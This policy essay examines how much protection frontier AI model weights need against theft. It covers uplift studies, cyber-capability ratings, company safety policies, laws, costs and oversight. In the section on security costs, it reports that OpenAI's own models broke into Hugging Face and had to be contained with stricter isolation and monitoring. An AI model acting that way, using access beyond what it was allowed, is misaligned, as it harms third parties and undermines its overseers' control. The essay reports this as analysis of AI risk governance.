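Two careful studies have tried to measure what a model adds to an attacker's abilities, and both tested models from 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes one of them, OpenAI's August 2025 test of gpt-oss. OpenAI weakened the larger model's refusals, trained it to be as good as possible at dangerous biology and hacking, and compared it with other models. In both fields, the altered model did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the level that OpenAI rated High risk. It was at most slightly better at biology than other open-weight models.

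The relevant comparison for theft is with other open-weight models, but OpenAI tested the models on questions and exercises, not with people trying to carry out an attack.

Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly divided 153 novices into two groups and asked them to do laboratory work similar to some of the steps in making a virus. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others, a difference easily explained by chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The most striking difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely,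 but with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't give beginners the skills of a virologist, but it can't rule out that AI more than doubled their chance of success on a typical task. Only nine people completed the core tasks, too few to detect any effect that wasn't very large. The trial also provides little evidence about trained scientists in a state laboratory, who are more likely than novices to work for an organization that can steal weights.

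Models have improved greatly since then. In September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, the level above High. The rating means that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, no earlier model had reached that level, and Astra found and combined two such flaws during testing. OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's strongest hacking features.

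The 2025 results are therefore no reason to worry less about hacking with a stolen Astra. But the Critical rating describes what Astra can do, not how much it would add to what attackers can already do with free models. Astra led GLM-5.3 by 11 points in October, more than the 8-point jump from GPT-5.4 to Mythos Preview that had alarmed governments. A thief would probably gain a substantial advantage in hacking, at least until the next strong open-weight release.

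### Measuring what theft adds

A company could answer much of the question of what a thief would gain by testing its helpful-only model against the best open-weight model with its refusals removed. For hacking, an independent team could give both models the same private targets, tools and budget, and include defenders who respond to the attacks. The team could then publish how many targets only the company's model broke into, and what each successful attack cost. Repeating the test whenever a strong open-weight model came out would show how quickly that number fell.

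In biology, measuring the gain would require a trial in which people attempt harmless stand-ins for dangerous procedures. One group would use the closed model and the other an open-weight model, both with internet access. If the trial measured only whether people finished, it would have to be much larger than the 2026 trial. It would need about 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in completion from 6% to 12% at the usual significance level. If the researchers chose tasks that 40% of people could already complete, about 170 people in each group would give the same chance of detecting a rise to 55%. The trial should include trained scientists as well as novices, because a model that makes no difference to a beginner might save an expert months.

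Companies should include their strongest unreleased models in both tests. If those models broke into no more targets than the best free model and didn't help the scientists finish sooner, the skeptics would be largely right, and a company would lose its investment in a theft without much added danger. If a model broke into dozens of targets that no free model could, its weights would be worth stealing even for a few months' use.

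## How much weight security to require, and who should require it

If tests showed that a stolen model would let someone do far more harm than one that anyone can download, somebody would have to decide how well its owner must protect it. So far, AI companies have mostly decided this themselves, in policies they write and can change.

### What Anthropic recommends and what it promises

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8, and Anthropic still listed it as the current version in early December. For each of several dangerous abilities, it sets out both what Anthropic plans to do and what Anthropic thinks every frontier developer should do. For misuse, it recommends that every frontier developer make "a strong argument" that neither using its products nor stealing its weights would make certain people significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

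A company can't pass this test with good refusals alone, because the test covers both routes. It could still pass after a model was stolen if the thieves gained nothing they couldn't have downloaded. Which people the argument has to cover depends on what the model can do.

| What the model can do | Whom the argument must cover | Recommended security for weights |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and fairly small teams | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
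| Stand in for the rare experts needed to develop new ones | Well-funded, well-staffed groups | Roughly SL4 |
| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Everyone, including teams backed by leading states | Roughly SL4, plus controls on insiders up to the chief executive |

SL4 looks too low for the last row, because stealing a model that could automate AI research would probably be one of any leading state's top priorities, and only SL5 is meant to stop top-priority operations. However, Anthropic says the level should depend on the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety regime. States that joined such a regime would no longer have to treat each other as threats to their weights. The security a company needs would then depend partly on diplomacy and on whether those states kept their word.

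Anthropic commits to less than it recommends for the whole industry. For models that could help make known weapons, it will keep at least its present protections, and it expects to meet the industry-wide test. For models that could help develop new weapons, it promises protections at least as strong as the present ones, applied to more uses, but not SL4. For automated research, it promises ambitious security research projects and AI-analyzed logs of all critical development work, but doesn't name a security level. It says it "cannot commit" to following its industry-wide recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

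Anthropic's earlier policy promised more than its current one. It matched levels of ability to required protections and included a commitment to pause, as Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The remaining commitments depend on competitors. If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that can automate AI research, and there is clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon, it will delay as needed until it can make the strong argument. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match them, again delaying if necessary. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz points out that this leaves out the most likely case, a close competitor with weaker protections.

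Mowshowitz also objects that Anthropic judges its own arguments. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve each Risk Report. The board and an oversight trust must also approve it if the case for going ahead depends heavily on what other developers are doing. The policy requires outside review only if the trust asks for it, or if a report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits information that matters for judging the risk.

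### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, instead lists security practices that OpenAI will require for any model with a High level of dangerous ability. These include strictly limited access, several overlapping defenses, round-the-clock monitoring, regular outside audits, and approval from more than one person for changes to critical infrastructure. At the next level, Critical, safeguards must be adequate while the model is still in development. The list does not specify a RAND level. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called for OpenAI to state which attackers it did and did not plan to withstand, and to share results from people hired to attack it. Without that information, outsiders can check whether OpenAI has the listed practices but not whether they are enough.

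OpenAI wrote in that framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. On August 18, 2026, it was still promising a revision, although it already had preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached Critical. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework matches model abilities to RAND's security levels. The September 2025 version recommends SL2 for models that could give serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that substantially accelerate AI development, and SL4 for models that could fully automate an AI research team. This is the easiest of the three policies to check. However, SL2 isn't meant to stop criminal syndicates, so it is a modest level for a model that helps people make weapons.

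All three companies leave themselves room to do less if others do less. Google DeepMind says its adoption of its own framework may depend on whether others adopt something similar. OpenAI may loosen its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but only if this wouldn't meaningfully raise the overall risk. It would also have to confirm rigorously what the other developer had done, announce the change, and stay more protective than that developer.

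### What the law requires

European and American laws now address weight security, but none of the main ones requires a specific RAND security level. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Signatories must state which attackers they intend to stop, including at least insiders and non-state outsiders, and adopt security measures to match. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for these models in August 2026.

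The code exempts a model from its security commitment if the model is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. In effect, the skeptics' argument about free substitutes is already part of European practice. The exemption is easy to apply to an old model that is worse at everything, but much harder to apply to one that trails the best open-weight model on average and beats it at hacking.

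California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorized copying or changes. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is one such document, and also summarizes how the company follows the EU code. It lists encryption, approval by several people, limits on how fast staff can query unreleased models, and restricted outbound connections. A company with weaker protections could also comply if it described them accurately and kept to them.

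SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Theft of a model's weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or injury. A spy agency that copied a model and used it quietly would probably cause no injury that anyone could trace to the theft, so the developer would not report it under this law. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It largely follows California's law but shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours.

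The US government briefly planned to control exports of weights as well. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required licenses to send abroad the weights of the most powerful closed models, defined as those trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. The rule exempted open-weight models. In May, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime.

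The rule's withdrawal had a limited effect on the risk of theft, because thieves don't apply for licenses. The rule would have helped mainly indirectly, by giving the government a say over which foreign data centers could hold copies of the weights. Officials can still intervene case by case, as they did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, but that order concerned access to the models, not the security of their weights.

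### Whether Anthropic met its own standard

Rules that let a company choose its own standard depend on outsiders being able to tell whether it has met that standard. Anthropic's earlier policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), shows how hard this can be. It committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Its third tier of safeguards, ASL-3, called for strong protection against most attackers trying to steal weights.

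Version 2.2 took effect on May 14, 2025, the same month that Anthropic first applied ASL-3 to a model. It narrowed the standard by excluding all sophisticated insiders, where the previous text had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic explained that the danger it had in mind, help with known biological weapons, came from large numbers of people getting an unguarded model. It thought a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to give that many people access, and that few employees were capable of stealing a model.

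That reasoning seems right about an employee who steals a model for one buyer. It is weaker for an employee who posts the weights online, as someone did with Meta's first Llama model, because a single theft then gives everyone an unguarded copy.

One critic argued in a public exchange that Anthropic was falling short even of the narrowed standard. Anthropic's models run in data centers owned by other companies, whose managers and executives have their own interests. The critic estimated that hundreds of people, or perhaps only tens, therefore had both the opportunity and a motive to take the weights. The critic said that calling people at another company "sophisticated insiders" excluded them from the standard in a way that few readers of the policy would have noticed.

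Someone at Anthropic replied that, as far as they knew, the company was highly protected against everyone the standard covered, including partners' employees who could physically reach the machines but had no authorized access to the weights. They said a theft by someone outside the standard's scope would still be a security incident. They added that the judgment wasn't theirs to make and that they didn't know every detail of how Anthropic had checked its partners.

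The two sides never settled the matter. The critic has the better case on clarity, since a reader of the policy could reasonably have expected it to cover a cloud company's executives. Neither side produced evidence that would show whether the protections failed. The yearly outside review in the current policy wouldn't show this either, because it covers whether Anthropic followed its main procedures but doesn't cover results. An auditor could probably find out by listing everyone at the partner companies who can reach the weights, then testing whether those people could copy them.

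### What stricter security costs

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the best public account of how tight security affects a frontier laboratory. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI isolated its research systems more strictly and reduced standing access, which it says brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It paused reinforcement learning, training that rewards good results, for two weeks on models it meant to release. In mid-August its largest planned run was still on hold, and many Astra experiments were waiting to move to more secure systems. The new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work it monitored.

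OpenAI took these steps to contain its own models, so the figures don't measure the burden of SL4. But some of the same controls would also hinder a thief, and using them for that purpose would slow researchers in the same way.

A lasting slowdown in research matters more than a two-week pause. Suppose a company is three months ahead of its nearest competitor, and strict security makes its research 20% slower. Its lead shrinks by a fifth of a month every month and is gone after 15 months. With a 5% slowdown, the lead lasts five years. No company has published how much weight security slows its research, and people who disagree about whether SL4 is too burdensome may be assuming different slowdowns.

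If a security rule slowed competing companies equally, the leader would stay ahead. This is the main argument for common rules, but a national rule wouldn't slow foreign competitors. A country worried about falling behind can require stricter security and gradually lose part of its lead, or risk losing most of it at once to theft.

### Who should pay

A company that weighs only its own losses will spend too little on preventing theft. In another invented example, stricter security costs $1 billion a year and lowers the yearly chance of theft from 10% to 4%. A theft would cost the company $5 billion and everyone else $45 billion. The company's expected saving is 6% of $5 billion, or $300 million, so it would decline. Society's expected saving is 6% of $50 billion, or $3 billion, which is three times the cost and would justify a legal requirement or public money. If the total harm from a theft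 were only $10 billion, as some skeptics might expect, the saving would be $600 million, and the extra security wouldn't be worth its cost even for society as a whole.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that the US government should contribute expertise and money, but that the companies and their backers can afford to do more themselves. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, and the foundation that owns about a quarter of it has committed an initial $25 billion to philanthropy. The essay suggests funding security research that everyone could use, such as tools that automatically check whether a supplier has tampered with software.

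Public help therefore seems most useful for things a company can't buy. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the highest levels of protection for research ideas might need government support. It advises companies that may want those levels to start planning now for secure buildings, staff vetting and supplier checks, because these can take years.

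Guarding ideas at the strictest levels might mean restricting researchers' travel and communication and housing them in shielded rooms. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues allow for a company that protects its weights at level 4 but its ideas only at level 2. Staff would find this much easier to live with, and it fits Brundage's view that weights are easier to protect than ideas.

Guarding only the weights leaves a developer's ideas open to theft, and those ideas would greatly reduce the computing a thief needs to train a model. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed to train a language model to a given level of performance. At that rate, someone who stole a year's worth of ideas could train an equivalent model with roughly a third of the computing. They would still have to train it, which a state could do but a terrorist group couldn't. Guarding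 the weights alone is therefore a reasonable answer to misuse by small groups, but only a partial answer to competition between states.

### Who decides what is enough

OpenAI wants governments to require developers and the companies that host models to secure the systems they control. Anthropic thinks outside bodies should ultimately judge whether a developer's safety argument is adequate, using standards that countries try to harmonize.

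An American proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would go further. Within six months, federal agencies would publish hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, much as the government already does for dangerous pathogens. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, which would answer Mowshowitz's complaint that companies grade themselves. But six months is very little time to settle what SL4 should involve, given that RAND's experts disagreed deeply about what would stop a state attacker. Anthropic also says it gave up fixed lists of controls for future models because they were too rigid.

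Mowshowitz also has doubts about the government, because judging every safety argument would give it a veto over releases, which it could use to extract concessions unrelated to safety. The June order makes this a practical concern, at least if Anthropic was right that the jailbreak that prompted it was minor.

Secrecy can also concentrate power inside companies. If only a few cleared employees and officials know what the strongest models can do, nobody else can challenge the company's account of the risks or notice if its leaders use a model for their own ends. Since July, Anthropic has had to share its complete Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, rather than with all staff who have ordinary clearance. The rest of those staff get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic's reason is that some details are too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. That is sensible, but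 the change leaves fewer people able to object.

A company can guard its weights and still let the public know what its model can do. Outside researchers can test the model through a narrow interface without being able to copy it, and the company can publish the results. Some security controls also limit the power of the people in charge. Anthropic's industry-wide recommendations for the most advanced models include restrictions that the chief executive can't get around. If no one person can copy the weights or use an unrestricted version unobserved, the company is safer from both spies and its own leadership. Such controls would do little against a government that lawfully took over the model.

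### What would settle the level

Stricter security is worth requiring if it costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent, which is the reduction in the chance of theft multiplied by the harm an average theft would add. If SL4 cost a company $2 billion a year more than SL3, including lost research, it might cut the yearly chance of theft by six percentage points. In that case, it would be worth requiring if an average theft added more than about $33 billion of harm.

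Comparisons with the best open-weight model would help to estimate the harm. People hired to attempt a theft could show how much harder it became after an upgrade, though their attempts would reveal less about what states could do. The slowdown in research is the easiest of the three to measure, but nobody seems to have published a measurement. *Closing the AI Security Gap* suggests that companies try stricter security first on their most dangerous internal models, and regularly survey staff about how it affects their work. A company could move half of the teams that use those models to the stricter systems a few months before the rest, then compare how long similar projects took. If the stricter systems took up only 3% of those teams' time, the objection that security ruins research would be much weaker. At 30%, a government would need strong evidence of harm before requiring the systems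 everywhere.

How much security to require, and who should require it, has to be decided before the models that need it exist. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's first security roadmap, published in February 2026, set a July 2027 target for a broad improvement in security, but Anthropic acknowledged in it that AI might automate research as early as the start of that year. A company that waits for proof that a model needs SL4 may therefore have to run it for months without SL4.

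Some requirements would be worth having whichever side is right about the level. A law could make each developer state which attackers it can stop and have an independent examiner check the claim. The law could also require developers to report any theft of a frontier model's weights confidentially, even if no one has been hurt. These steps would cost little compared with SL4, and they would produce some of the evidence needed to judge whether SL4 is worth its cost.
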